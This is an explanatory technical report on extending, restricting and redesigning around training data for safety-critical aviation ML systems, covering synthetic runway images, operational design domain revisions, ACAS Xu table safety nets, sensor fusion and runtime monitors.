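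When there are too many parameters to divide the space into cells, the generator can instead produce data where the kernel density estimate favoured by Hirschle and colleagues is low. A wide bump around each data point can hide a small gap, just as a wide bin can.

Both methods need a rule for choosing which combinations to generate. Stefani and colleagues suggest using a statistical model of how parameters occur together to prioritize likely combinations.

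Lindén and colleagues took their positions from recorded air traffic instead. They first fitted normal distributions to the aircraft's height and sideways position at each distance from the runway. Because these distributions are symmetrical, they produced aircraft on a side of the centreline where no recorded flight had been. They then shifted each recorded position by up to 20 metres in each direction, which avoided this problem and kept some late turns towards the runway that the fitted distributions had lost. The choice of method made little difference to the detectors' scores.

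Coverage-driven generation suits the collision-avoidance networks because the simulator produces the same kind of numbers the networks receive in flight. For a camera, the simulator must also produce realistic images; otherwise, a program can fill every cell labelled "fog" with images that do not resemble fog. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose a similar requirements-driven approach for automated driving, where recording rare situations depends on chance and can be dangerous.

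### Whether synthetic images can stand in for real ones

Synthetic images can help to train a detector without being good enough to test it. For training, Chigot and colleagues provide evidence on night landings, the condition that Google Earth Studio could not supply to the runway team. They had 1,000 real daytime images for training and added 10,000 images from X-Plane 12, half of them at night. The tests used 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight other airports. Average precision is on a scale of 0 to 100:

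| Training images | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers at each training step | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, in equal numbers and with domain adaptation | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Domain adaptation here adds a training objective that makes the detector represent real and synthetic runways similarly. It improved little on random mixing, and resampling to equal numbers of real and synthetic images did slightly worse.

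The synthetic images nearly tripled the night score, but it remained more than 20 points below the daytime score in each mixed case. Part of the gain may have come from the synthetic set's 199 airports, since the real training images covered only 19. A night test of a detector trained on real and synthetic daytime images would separate the effect of the additional airports from that of the night images.

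Training on synthetic images does not always bring a measurable benefit. Lindén and colleagues trained a detector on synthetic images before training it on real landing videos, and its score rose from 78.5 to 79.5, but the increase was not statistically significant. All ten videos showed the same airport, so the detector had already learned the test runway from real images. The researchers expect a larger benefit on unfamiliar runways.

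For testing, the newest evidence is *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether synthetic drone images lead to the same choice of model as real ones. In one case, four systems looked for road debris in 76 real images and in 200 synthetic ones, which an image model had produced by editing real drone footage. All four scored lower on the synthetic images, by 0.08 to 0.21 on a scale of 0 to 1, but their order stayed the same. The best system also stayed first in all 10,000 random resamples of each set. The types of error changed more, with one system's false alarms rising from 1.9 per real image to 10.2 per synthetic image.

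In the other case, four detectors looked for people and vehicles, and all scored higher on the synthetic images. The best detector on real images came last on synthetic ones:

| Detector | Average precision, real | Average precision, synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

The real scores are close together, and Zhi and colleagues did not calculate the uncertainty for this case. The two sets also showed different scenes, so the generated appearance may not be the only cause. A separate comparison of similar scenes still found large differences in content. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real images of illegal parking but in none of the synthetic ones. The synthetic images also had too few small objects. For three of the five scene types, at most about 1% of the synthetic objects were as small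 as the smallest quarter of the real ones.

A certifier needs accurate scores as well as the correct ranking of models, because a safety requirement sets an absolute threshold. If the threshold were an average precision of 30, RF-DETR would pass on the synthetic images and fail on the real ones. Zhi and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests should complement real ones, and that a team must show that the synthetic tests are valid for each task, set of conditions and group of models.

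One response is to train on synthetic data and save the real data for testing. *LARD* (2023) does this in one of its tasks, using synthetic images for training and hand-labelled frames from real landings for testing. *Synthetic-to-Real ViT-Based Pose Estimation of a Noncooperative UAV* (2026) does the same for a model that estimates a drone's orientation, with 100,000 synthetic images for development and 77,077 images from a real infrared sensor for the final evaluation. Every reported score on real images therefore measures how well training on synthetic images transfers.

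Synthetic images can help fill a gap in the data only if the team can obtain real test data from that gap. The team needs real fog images to show that generated fog resembles real fog, but those are the images it lacks. A good match in clear weather does not prove a match in fog. A small real sample can expose a large difference, but even 200 independent images without a miss would support only the claim that the detector misses fewer than about 1.5% of runways. The team can then use synthetic images to search for weaknesses, but it cannot count thousands of them as recorded landings.

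### When to stop extending the data

As a team adds data, it should track the score on a development set of real images, kept separate from the final test set. If the score levels off below the requirement, more data of the same kind will probably not help. The people detector reached this point when larger batches of pasted and simulated images brought no improvement. The team can then try another source of data, up to the number of attempts it agreed in advance.

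The team should report the number of flights, airports and drone types alongside the number of images, because the number of images can grow without the data covering more operating conditions.

Sometimes no available source provides credible data for an operating condition. Lindén and colleagues planned to include rain but dropped it because the simulator did not render the textures correctly. If a team can neither correct the simulator nor record data in the real condition, it has to revise the requirements or the architecture.

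Even after a team extends the data set successfully, performance can still fall below what the system requires. Chigot and colleagues' best detector scored 43.8 at night and 67.5 by day. If a landing system needed a score of 60 in both conditions, and more images did not raise the night score to that level, the team would have to exclude night landings or support the detector with another sensor.

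## Revising the stated operating conditions

A team that cannot obtain data for a condition can remove it from the stated ODD, but aircraft will still encounter the condition. Engineers then have to decide which part of the system will handle it, or tell pilots when they must not use the system.

### A restriction inside the constituent

Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a function used during takeoff. They start from the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number at which an aircraft may fly, and allocate part of it to an ML constituent. The constituent ODD runs from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and from standstill to Mach 0.4. There is too little data on takeoffs below sea level to train a model, so the engineers restrict the model ODD to 0 feet and above but leave the constituent ODD unchanged.

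The constituent therefore still has to work in the 1,300-foot strip that its model does not cover. Kaakai and colleagues require that the model not receive inputs from the strip and that the constituent receive and process them. Similarly, the subsystem around the constituent must handle inputs from outside the constituent ODD.

| Takeoff conditions | Model | Constituent | Surrounding subsystem |
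|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15,000 ft, up to Mach 0.4 | Processes the input | Passes the input to the model | Passes the input to the constituent |
| −1,300 to 0 ft, up to Mach 0.4 | Must not receive the input | Must process it without the model | Passes the input to the constituent |
| Above Mach 0.4 | Must not receive the input | Must not receive the input | Must process it without the constituent |

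Kaakai and colleagues suggest keeping these inputs away from the model by filtering them out, detecting them in the subsystem, or switching to an alternative function. Filtering alone would leave the constituent with no output for a takeoff it has to support, so another method, such as a conventional calculation from performance tables, must supply it.

The strip is only 8% of the altitude range, but aircraft pass through it. An aircraft that takes off from a runway at −1,000 feet and climbs at 2,000 feet per minute reaches 0 feet half a minute later. The system then has to switch from the alternative function to the model during the climb, and the designers must check that the output does not jump.

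Kaakai and colleagues do not specify whether "altitude" means height above sea level or pressure altitude, which instruments calculate from air pressure. At 1,040 hectopascals, a runway at sea level has a pressure altitude of about −700 feet. If the function uses pressure altitude, high-pressure weather would put ordinary coastal airports inside the strip.

Restricting the model also creates new boundary cases. A takeoff at Mach 0.1 and 0 feet is well inside the constituent ODD but on the edge of the model ODD. A stationary aircraft at 0 feet is at one of the model ODD's corners. Kaakai and colleagues require correct behaviour at edges and feasible corners, so the team needs enough test data at the altitude where it set the model's limit.

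To lift the restriction, the team would collect takeoff data from low-lying runways, extend the model ODD down to −1,300 feet and verify the model in the added range. The constituent's operating conditions would not change, because they already include the strip.

### When real use exceeds the stated limit

The stated conditions can also be narrower than real use. Aircraft with high takeoff weights, such as cargo aircraft, often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Kaakai and colleagues suggest that either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover it when cargo operators use the system. In the second case, the ODD as operated extends to Mach 0.5.

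A limit on Mach number would not be enough if the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, because a cargo aircraft stays within the limit for most of its takeoff run and climb, then leaves the ODD. The designers would need to add aircraft type or takeoff weight as a parameter and tell operators about this restriction, so that crews know before departure that they cannot use the function.

If the designers missed a requirement, they need data from Mach 0.4 to 0.5 and a model verified at those speeds. Until they have both, the surrounding subsystem has to handle that range. Kaakai and colleagues expect such errors to emerge during testing, during ODD validation or from in-service data.

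### How the landing system's conditions changed

The vision-based landing system went through more revisions, several of which changed the operating conditions for the whole system. Cappi and colleagues narrowed those conditions twice, and Bougacha and colleagues revised them again for the LARD 2.0 data set.

| Revision | Stated conditions | Reason | Status in LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Any landing inside the approach cone | The geometry of a landing | Cone redefined |
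| Simpler task | Striped threshold markings; aircraft inside only one runway's cone; whole runway visible | A detector can hardly choose between parallel runways | Several runways allowed; markings still required |
| Image generator's limits | Clear daylight, with no clouds or precipitation | Google Earth Studio could not simulate anything else realistically | Good weather still required |
| LARD 2.0 | Airports with one or more runways; new cone | Most commercial traffic uses airports with several runways | – |

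The two limits have different causes, so they need different remedies. The daylight limit came from the tool that produced the images, so a better tool could remove its cause. The one-runway limit came from the detector's task, so lifting it required a new definition of a correct answer. Cappi and colleagues had expected the detector to pick out the runway on which the aircraft must land. Bougacha and colleagues instead require it to find every runway whose approach cone contains the aircraft, so another part of the system has to select the assigned runway.

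Microsoft Flight Simulator had made the daylight limit obsolete for Cappi and colleagues, but LARD 2.0 kept the restriction to good weather so that its five image sources would be easier to compare. A new simulator removes an obstacle, but the restriction remains until somebody generates the missing images, shows they are realistic and verifies a detector on them.

The requirement for striped markings also has a new purpose, which is to exclude smaller runways with other markings at airports with several runways. Pilots can check this limit on an airport chart before departure, but the camera may still see an excluded runway beside an included one.

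Bougacha and colleagues also dropped airports whose satellite images were too poor to use, which cut their list from the world's 300 busiest airports to 260. This need not narrow the ODD, because a blurred satellite image does not make the real runway harder to see. It would narrow the ODD if the rejected airports shared a real feature, such as a type of terrain or worn markings, that the remaining 260 lack. The team should check for this before claiming to cover major airports in general.

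### The cost of allowing only one runway

According to Bougacha and colleagues, airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, so a system limited to single-runway airports would be of no use for most flights. Each further restriction reduces the share of flights covered. If, for illustration, half of the remaining traffic landed in clear daylight, a system also limited to those conditions would work on only 10% of landings.

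Cappi and colleagues allow a second runway in the image, provided that the aircraft is outside that runway's approach cone. For example, two parallel runways might be 300 metres apart, with their thresholds side by side. The original cone extends 4° to each side of the centreline, so an aircraft lined up with one runway is inside the other's cone only when it is more than 300 / tan 4°, or about 4,300 metres, from the aiming point. At shorter distances, the landing meets the restriction.

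The 80% is therefore an upper limit on the traffic lost under that wording, but the wording is awkward to use. The system would be outside its ODD at the start of the approach and enter it about 2.3 nautical miles from the aiming point. The detector could also still draw a box around the neighbouring runway, which can be visible even when it is outside the cone.

### Comparing the old cone with the new one

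Bougacha and colleagues describe the new approach cone as tighter. That is true of the lateral angle and of the end nearest the runway, but most other ranges became wider. The reference points also moved, so the old and new numbers are not directly comparable.

| Parameter | Original cone | LARD 2.0 cone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, as stated | 148 to 5,556 m before the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m before the threshold |
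| Distance, measured from the threshold | From 5,256 m before it to 152 m beyond it | From 6,000 to 280 m before it |
| Lateral path angle | ±4°, measured at the aiming point | ±3°, measured at the threshold |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8°, measured at the aiming point | −1.8° to −5.2°, measured 305 m beyond the threshold |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24°; ±18.5° in the last segment, from 2,500 m |
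| Roll | ±10° | ±30° beyond 4,500 m; ±15° from there to 2,500 m; ±10° closer in |

At 5,000 metres before the threshold, the original cone was about 740 metres wide and ran from 204 to 352 metres above the runway. The new cone is about 520 metres wide there and runs from 167 to 483 metres. Its cross-section at that distance is about 50% larger than the original's, and it is smaller only within about 500 metres of the threshold. The total volume of permitted positions has more than doubled, from about 0.22 to 0.48 cubic kilometres.

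The range of permitted attitudes has grown even more. The product of the pitch, yaw and roll ranges is 18 times its original value in the farthest segment and almost five times in the nearest. A data set that filled the original cone would therefore leave much of the new one empty. Images rejected under the old limits may fall within the new ones, so a team that widens its cone should recheck them.

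The earlier conditions required the whole runway to be visible even when the aircraft had passed the threshold. The new distance limits resolve this conflict because the aircraft is always at least 280 metres short of the threshold in the new cone.

Wider limits can also distort the data if the team samples uniformly between them. With roll angles sampled this way over ±30°, two-thirds of the images in the farthest segment show a bank of more than 10°. An aircraft turning towards the runway may reach such angles, but most aircraft on a straight approach fly almost level. Bougacha and colleagues sampled uniformly, although their generator also accepts normal distributions and recorded flight paths. They revised the conditions partly because the first version produced unrealistic landings, and widening the ranges does not correct that problem by itself.

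### What a restriction requires from the rest of the system

A restriction that reaches the system level requires a new safety assessment, an operating limitation, a way to recognise the boundary and a fallback.

The safety assessment changes because the system will now be unavailable by design. If the landing system works only in clear daylight, the crew can plan for having no guidance from it on night flights. Losing guidance during an approach because cloud drifts across the runway is more dangerous, and assessors have to analyse this transition separately. At 70 metres per second, an airliner flies through the whole LARD 2.0 cone in about 82 seconds, which leaves little time to notice the change and respond.

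An operating limitation specifies when users may rely on the system, so it has to use terms they can apply. "Inside only one runway's approach cone" is a workable rule for sorting images, but pilots would need a list of approved runways and the distance at which they may engage the system on each.

A person or system must also recognise when conditions are outside the stated limits, and what a person sees may differ from what the sensor records. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes flight tests of a visual landing system whose camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure time of 5 milliseconds. In challenging light, its images were darker than the scene looked to the human eye. A pilot who judges daylight by looking out of the window could therefore use such a system in light that is too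 weak for its camera.

An automatic check can be wrong too. Bougacha and colleagues found that a position near the edge of the cone could be inside it in one image source and outside it in another, because the sources used different runway coordinates. They therefore added tolerance margins to their labels. An aircraft that calculates whether it is inside the cone would need a similar margin for errors in its position and in the runway database. Designing the monitor that enforces the boundary is part of the architecture work.

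The fallback depends on whether a pilot is flying. Balduzzi and colleagues considered using their system for pilot assistance and for full autonomy. With pilot assistance, the pilot can continue the landing by other means or abandon it. A fully autonomous aircraft needs another function that can do the same in the conditions that the restriction excludes. The same daylight limit might therefore be acceptable for pilot assistance but not for full autonomy.

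Belcaid and colleagues avoid part of the boundary problem in their drone-detection system by restricting where customers may install it. Distant aeroplanes and helicopters can look like drones. The team treats them as outliers and proposes forbidding installation near airports to make them as rare as necessary. An inspector can check this limit once, on a map, and the system does not have to recognise it during operation.

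The ban makes aircraft appear less often, but some will still appear. Helicopters also fly to hospitals, and an airliner can appear on camera many kilometres from its airport. The system therefore needs a defined response to an aircraft in view. The ban could also be expensive, because airports have a strong interest in detecting drones.

Other limits in the drone system's ODD are harder to justify because the intruder chooses the conditions. The ODD covers 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., light from sunny to slightly cloudy, and drones with two or four rotors. An operator trying to enter the area unseen can come at night or use a fixed-wing drone. Engineers can estimate from records how often a landing system will encounter an excluded condition, but past frequency is a poor guide for a surveillance system because intruders may seek out the condition once they learn of it. The site therefore needs another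 form of protection during the excluded hours.

### Restricting use in the car industry

The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, because a function's specification or performance is inadequate for a situation. A gap in data coverage that leads to wrong outputs fits this description. Developers can reduce the risk under the standard by improving the function or restricting its use. Cappi and colleagues note that the standard takes its concept of an operational design domain (ODD) from the SAE standards for automated driving.

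The operational design domain (ODD) applies to the whole driving feature, so drivers notice a restriction at once, whereas pilots may never notice the restriction on the takeoff model. An aviation team can compensate for a restriction in more parts of the system, but it also has more interfaces where it has to check who is responsible for the excluded conditions.

The related standard ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which consists of the real-world conditions the system may encounter. Cappi and colleagues explain that nobody can specify the target domain completely, so designers should choose an ODD as close to it as possible. By that criterion, a restriction that helps the developer pass a data check still counts against the design if users regularly meet the excluded conditions.

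Cars and aircraft also have different fallbacks. A car can return control to its driver or, in some designs, stop at the roadside. An aircraft on final approach cannot stop, and although it can climb away and try again, that uses fuel and does not help if the excluded condition persists. A restriction that is reasonable for an optional driving feature may therefore be unacceptable for a landing function the crew depends on.

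### Deriving the operating conditions from data

The revisions above start from stated conditions and adjust them when the data fall short. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* reverses the order and calculates the ODD from recorded data. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, intend this for older systems without a complete description and for environments in which experts cannot write down how the parameters depend on each other. Their method has seven steps:

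1. Divide the records into those that belong to the ODD and, if available, those known to lie outside it. Set aside a random part of the first group for calibration.
2. Merge records that are closer together than the recording equipment can distinguish. The remaining points are the anchors.
3. Place a smooth bump over each anchor, with a height of 1 at the anchor and falling towards 0 with distance.
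4. Set each bump's width from the distance to the nearest other anchor. Anchors in dense regions get wide bumps and isolated ones get narrow bumps.
5. Combine the bumps into one score between 0 and 1 for every possible condition.
6. If a point known to lie outside scores too high, shrink the bump that contributes most to its score. Repeat until all such points score below a chosen limit.
7. Use the calibration records to choose the score above which a condition counts as inside the ODD.

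For a condition *x* with components *xₖ*, and an anchor *i* with components *aᵢₖ* and widths *wᵢₖ*, the bump and the combined score are

*αᵢ*(*x*) = exp(−½ Σₖ (*xₖ* − *aᵢₖ*)² / *wᵢₖ*²)  and  *α*(*x*) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − *αᵢ*(*x*)).

If two anchors each contribute 0.6 and the others contribute nothing, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so several nearby anchors support a condition more strongly than one does.

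A bump's largest possible width is the median distance between neighbouring anchors multiplied by √(ln *N*), where *N* is the number of anchors. For 622,110 anchors, the factor is about 3.7. In one dimension, an anchor whose nearest neighbour is five times the median distance away gets a bump about a twelfth as wide as the maximum, so a single unusual flight adds little to the ODD.

To set the threshold, the team first chooses the largest share of valid conditions it is willing to exclude. With 999 calibration records and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 100th-lowest calibration score. If future records come from the same process as the calibration records, a new one has at most a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold.

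The researchers applied the method to the vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance networks, for which earlier work had already defined an ODD. They tested a million conditions for each network, with a false-exclusion budget of 10%:

| Network | Anchors | Test conditions in the derived ODD that belong to the known ODD | Test conditions in the known ODD that the derived ODD includes |
|---|---|---|---|
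| Vertical | 622,110 | Over 99% | 59.2% |
| Horizontal | 385,925 | Over 99% | 46.1% |

The derived ODD seldom included conditions it should have excluded, but it missed about half of the known ODD. The researchers attribute this to the recorded encounters, which did not cover large parts of the known ODD. The 10% budget does not prevent such omissions because it applies only to conditions that occur as often as in the records, and conditions that were never recorded do not affect it.

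The researchers also tested whether the method can leave a hole in the middle of the data. They removed vertical encounters with an altitude difference of at most 300 feet and at most 8 seconds to closest approach, then measured what share of held-out points from this zone each boundary wrongly included. A convex boundary around the remaining data included 54.7% of these points. The derived ODD included 4.2%, or 0.55% after the researchers marked points from the zone as outside.

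This supports the method's geometry, but no collision-avoidance system could use such an exclusion, because the removed zone contains the encounters in which a collision is closest and pilots most need advice. The algorithm excludes any zone its users mark, so experts still have to decide which exclusions make sense.

In a synthetic test with five parameters and 1,000 anchors, the method wrongly included 86% of the conditions outside the true ODD when it used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so the calibration step is essential. The horizontal ODD also treats bearings of −179° and 179° as far apart, although they differ by only 2°. For camera systems, a team would have to apply the method to recorded parameters such as position and brightness, and the resulting ODD would not account for any relevant parameter the team left out.

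### Whether an ODD drawn around the data can fail a check

The obvious objection is that this is circular, because if the ODD includes only conditions near existing data, the data will always cover it. The calibration does not fix this, because it sets the threshold so that roughly the chosen share of held-out records falls outside, whatever the records contain.

Restricting the ODD by hand has the same effect. In the earlier visibility example, the data contained no fog and the Kullback-Leibler divergence was 0.59, a "fail". If the team excludes fog from the ODD and recalculates the shares of the other conditions, the divergence drops to 0.10, which counts as "good", even though the team has added no images. Cramér's V improves less, from 0.44 ("fail") to 0.36 ("poor").

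Passing a coverage check after such a change is therefore no evidence that the ODD is appropriate. EASA makes the same distinction in Issue 02 of its concept paper, where it asks applicants to confirm "the appropriateness of the defined ODD and of the data sets" (quoted in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*). If nobody has justified the ODD, data that fit it perfectly meet only the part of that objective about data sets.

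The researchers reply that the derived ODD is one piece of evidence in a larger safety case and does not replace expert judgement. The derived ODD becomes informative when the team compares it with conditions from an independent source. For the vertical network, the comparison showed that 41% of the test conditions in the known ODD had no adequate support in the data. This result was not fixed in advance, and the team can use it to decide where to run new simulations. However, the comparison requires a known ODD, which the method's intended users may lack.

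Later operational data provide another independent test of the ODD. Suppose a team derives an ODD from summer flights with a budget of 10%, and 30% of the following winter's flights fall outside it. The ODD then fails to describe the operation, even though the summer data covered the ODD. The researchers have not yet tested how well the method handles such changes between development and service. The percentage of flights outside the ODD can also hide a rare danger, because a condition that occurs on one flight in 10,000 hardly changes it.

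The objection is much weaker if the team uses the derived ODD only for the model. In the takeoff example, the engineers also set the model's boundary where their data ended. This was legitimate because the constituent ODD still came from the aircraft's requirements, and the difference between the two ODDs showed the engineers which conditions needed another solution. If they had also moved the constituent's boundary to 0 feet, its requirements would no longer have shown the gap, even though aircraft would still have been taking off from runways below sea level.

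Even an accurate description of real use does not show that a system is safe. The researchers acknowledge that the derived ODD includes unsafe conditions found in the records and excludes valid conditions missing from them. Adding records of cargo aircraft would extend the takeoff function's speed limit to about Mach 0.5, correcting a requirement the designers may have overlooked. The team would still have to show that the function gives correct outputs at that speed.

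## Revising the architecture around the model

A learned model needs data only for the conditions it has to handle. If a team cannot collect data for some conditions or exclude them from the system ODD, it may be able to redesign the ML constituent so that something else handles them. Conventional code can take over part of the task, several models can divide the conditions among themselves, or another sensor can supply information the camera cannot, though each change creates new requirements.

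### Leaving geometry to conventional code

Cappi and colleagues adapted their three-stage landing constituent from a Daedalean design. Two learned stages find the runway and its four corners, and conventional code calculates the aircraft's position from them. A single network could calculate the position directly from the image, but it would need examples of many runway widths at every distance to tell a narrow runway from a wider one farther away. With the illustrative camera used earlier, a runway threshold 45 metres wide appears 17 pixels wide at 5,256 metres, and so does a 60-metre threshold at 7,008 metres. Conventional code can instead look up the width in a runway database.

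The split also reduces what the corner-finding model's data must cover. This model receives only the part of the image inside the detector's box, so its data need not show runways throughout the full image. The data must still include imperfect boxes, because Cappi and colleagues accept any box that contains the whole runway with a set margin, and the model must work on all of them.

The conventional stage depends on correct runway coordinates and accurate corners. If it calculated distance only from the width of the threshold, a one-pixel error would change the result by about 300 metres at 3 nautical miles, but only 4 metres at half a nautical mile. The required corner accuracy therefore has to vary with distance. Failures also add up, so if each learned stage fails on 1% of images, the pipeline may fail on up to 2%. Cappi and colleagues call the division of requirements among the stages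 "non trivial" and leave it outside their study.

Cima and colleagues recommend using machine learning in as small a part of the design as possible. Their networks process single images, and a conventional filter combines the results over time, so the training data need not cover sequences of images. The filter works well only if the network's errors average zero and are uncorrelated between images. Averaging 25 estimates with independent errors of about 50 metres reduces the error to about 10 metres. But if haze makes the network place the runway 50 metres too far away in every image, the average will also be 50 metres off. Such repeated errors are more likely where training data are scarce, so the team has to measure the average error separately in each part of the constituent ODD.

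### Dividing the conditions by object size

The drone-detection system must find objects as small as half a metre at distances of up to 800 metres. Belcaid and colleagues divide the area it covers into three zones by distance and suggest that the system could run a different model for each range of object sizes. Their design uses one type of network, a compact version of the YOLOv3 object detector, and prepares images differently for the near and far zones.

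The camera produces images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but the network accepts only 640 by 640. Shrinking the whole image to fit would reduce a drone 21 pixels wide to 7 pixels. The team instead cuts each image into overlapping tiles:

| | Two nearer zones | Farthest zone |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | Three of 1,080 × 1,080 pixels | Eight of 640 × 640 pixels |
| Stated overlap | 50% | 30% |
| Resizing | To 640 × 640 pixels | None |
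| Width of a 21-pixel drone after resizing | 12 pixels | 21 pixels |

The training data for the farthest zone therefore do not need to include drones shrunk to a few pixels, but tile edges now cut through some drones. If the eight tiles are evenly spaced, they overlap by at least 200 pixels, so any drone smaller than that appears whole in at least one tile. The practical limit is lower because detectors perform worse near the edges of an image. The team also has to specify what the network should do with the partial drone in the neighbouring tile, and include these cases in the data.

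More tiles also take more time. The fastest version that Belcaid and colleagues tested needs 15 milliseconds per tile, or 45 milliseconds for three tiles and 120 for eight if it processes them one after another. They report that both schemes meet the 50-millisecond latency requirement. For the farthest zone, this can be true only if the limit applies to each tile or the tiles run in parallel, but processing them in batches brought no improvement.

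Dividing the conditions also requires a way to choose the right scheme for each drone. The radar could supply the distance, but the team considers its position data unreliable. If the system mistakes a distant drone for a near one, it shrinks an image that should stay at full size. Running both schemes on every image would avoid this error but increase the number of tiles to eleven.

### Keeping the original tables where the network is wrong

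A conventional solution sometimes exists but needs too much memory. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, stores precomputed advice in tables of about 4 gigabytes. For horizontal conflicts, the advice is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Neural networks can compress the tables but sometimes give different advice from the tables.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, propose a hybrid that uses the network where it provably matches the tables and keeps the original table entries elsewhere. They prepare it in four steps:

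1. They divide the possible encounters into boxes, using neighbouring values in the tables as the boundaries.
2. For each box, they determine which advisories the tables can give.
3. Verification software tries to prove that the network can give only those advisories anywhere in the box. A fast program settled many boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower programs worked on the rest for 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network.
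4. They store the table entries for every box that fails the check. These entries form the "safety net".

In flight, a check module determines whether the current encounter lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the advice from the table entries; otherwise, it uses the network's advice.

The proof covers every encounter inside a box, including those between table values, but only for a restricted problem. Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and set the time until loss of vertical separation to zero, which left 304,000 boxes. They argue that the chosen speeds are the worst case "most of the time", but this does not guarantee the result for other speeds. The unrestricted problem has about 36.8 billion boxes, which would take the slower programs more than 600 years at the same pace.

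Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, avoid these proofs by comparing the networks with the tables at every grid point. They built safety nets for two simplified research systems:

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks match the tables | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
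| Memory for the stored entries | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Even a poor network produces a correct hybrid, because the stored entries correct every mismatch, but that hybrid needs more memory. The data contain every grid point, so the network does not have to generalise to others. Christensen and colleagues therefore trained and tested it on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake. They argue that this satisfies EASA's objectives for generalisation and requirements-based testing across the grid.

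The guarantee covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest point. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings, which are 9° apart if evenly spaced, so rounding can shift the position of an intruder 10,000 feet away by almost 800 feet. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for states between grid points to future work.

A network can also match the tables across most of the grid yet make frequent errors in dangerous encounters. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tested five widely used ACAS Xu networks. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the aircraft was clear of conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of those that required a turn. A hybrid built on them would often use its stored entries in real conflicts. This is acceptable because the entries provide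 valid advice, so the system keeps working.

Boniol and colleagues also show that the function may not need a learned component. They encode the tables as binary decision diagrams, graphs of yes-or-no tests that store repeated patterns only once. Each of the five tables shrinks from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and the diagrams give the same advice as the tables at every grid point. The diagrams omit the score of each advisory, which ACAS Xu needs to weigh several intruders against each other, so this version can handle only one intruder at a time.

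A network that matches the tables may still give unsafe advice. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had proved for some of the networks, and found that the tables violated four. Either the tables or the properties are wrong in those cases, so a team needs to validate a conventional fallback as well as the network.

The hybrid works because the tables specify the correct advice for every grid point, but no such table exists for runway or drone images. Belcaid and colleagues say that finding an independent solution without machine learning "remains a challenge" because their function relies on image processing.

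### Adding another sensor

A second sensor, such as an infrared camera, can cover conditions in which the first one fails. The second sensor's model needs its own data, and the constituent needs a rule for combining the two models' results or choosing between them.

The benefit depends on whether the sensors fail together. Suppose two sensors each miss 5% of runways in haze. If their failures are independent, both miss the same runway in 0.25% of cases. But if both are ordinary cameras, the same patch of haze may hide the runway from both, and the joint rate could be as high as 5%. By the formula used earlier, showing a rate below 5% for one sensor takes 59 independent samples without a miss, while showing a joint rate below 0.25% takes about 1,200. A team that tests each sensor separately and multiplies the miss rates avoids most of this work, but it has to justify assuming that the failures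 are independent. Cima and colleagues recommend combining sensors with different types of errors, such as radar and the position reports that aircraft broadcast.

The rule for combining the sensors also affects what the system misses. In the drone system, the camera has to confirm what the radar finds. If, for illustration, the radar misses 10% of drones and the camera fails to confirm 20% of the rest, the system misses 28%. Requiring confirmation reduces false alarms but does not fill gaps in either sensor's coverage. To fill them, the system would have to raise an alarm when either sensor detects a drone, which would cause more false alarms.

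### Three types of runtime monitor

A runtime monitor leaves the model's task unchanged but rejects or reroutes cases that the model may get wrong. It can enforce the operating restrictions discussed earlier or activate a fallback. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes three types and tests them together on runway detection:

| Type | What it checks | Typical inputs | Version in the experiment |
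|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Whether conditions are within the stated limits | Other sensors, sometimes the image | Aircraft position and attitude against the landing cone |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | Whether the input resembles the training data | The model's inputs | Brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image |
| Out-of-model-scope monitor | Whether the model shows signs of an error | The model's internal values or outputs | Values from the last layer before the output |

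The ODD monitor applies fixed rules, which makes it the easiest to verify.

The researchers set the out-of-distribution monitor's thresholds using the training images. They fitted a statistical distribution to each of the four image properties, including entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. They then set thresholds at the extremes of each distribution, for example at 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any property falls outside its thresholds.

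The researchers built the out-of-model-scope monitor by recording the detector's internal values whenever it correctly found a runway in the training images. They grouped these values and enclosed each group in a multidimensional box. In operation, the monitor treats values outside all the boxes as a sign of error.

The monitors work in series. The ODD monitor and then the out-of-distribution monitor run before the detector, because neither depends on its results. The detector processes only the images that both accept, and the out-of-model-scope monitor then checks the detector's output.

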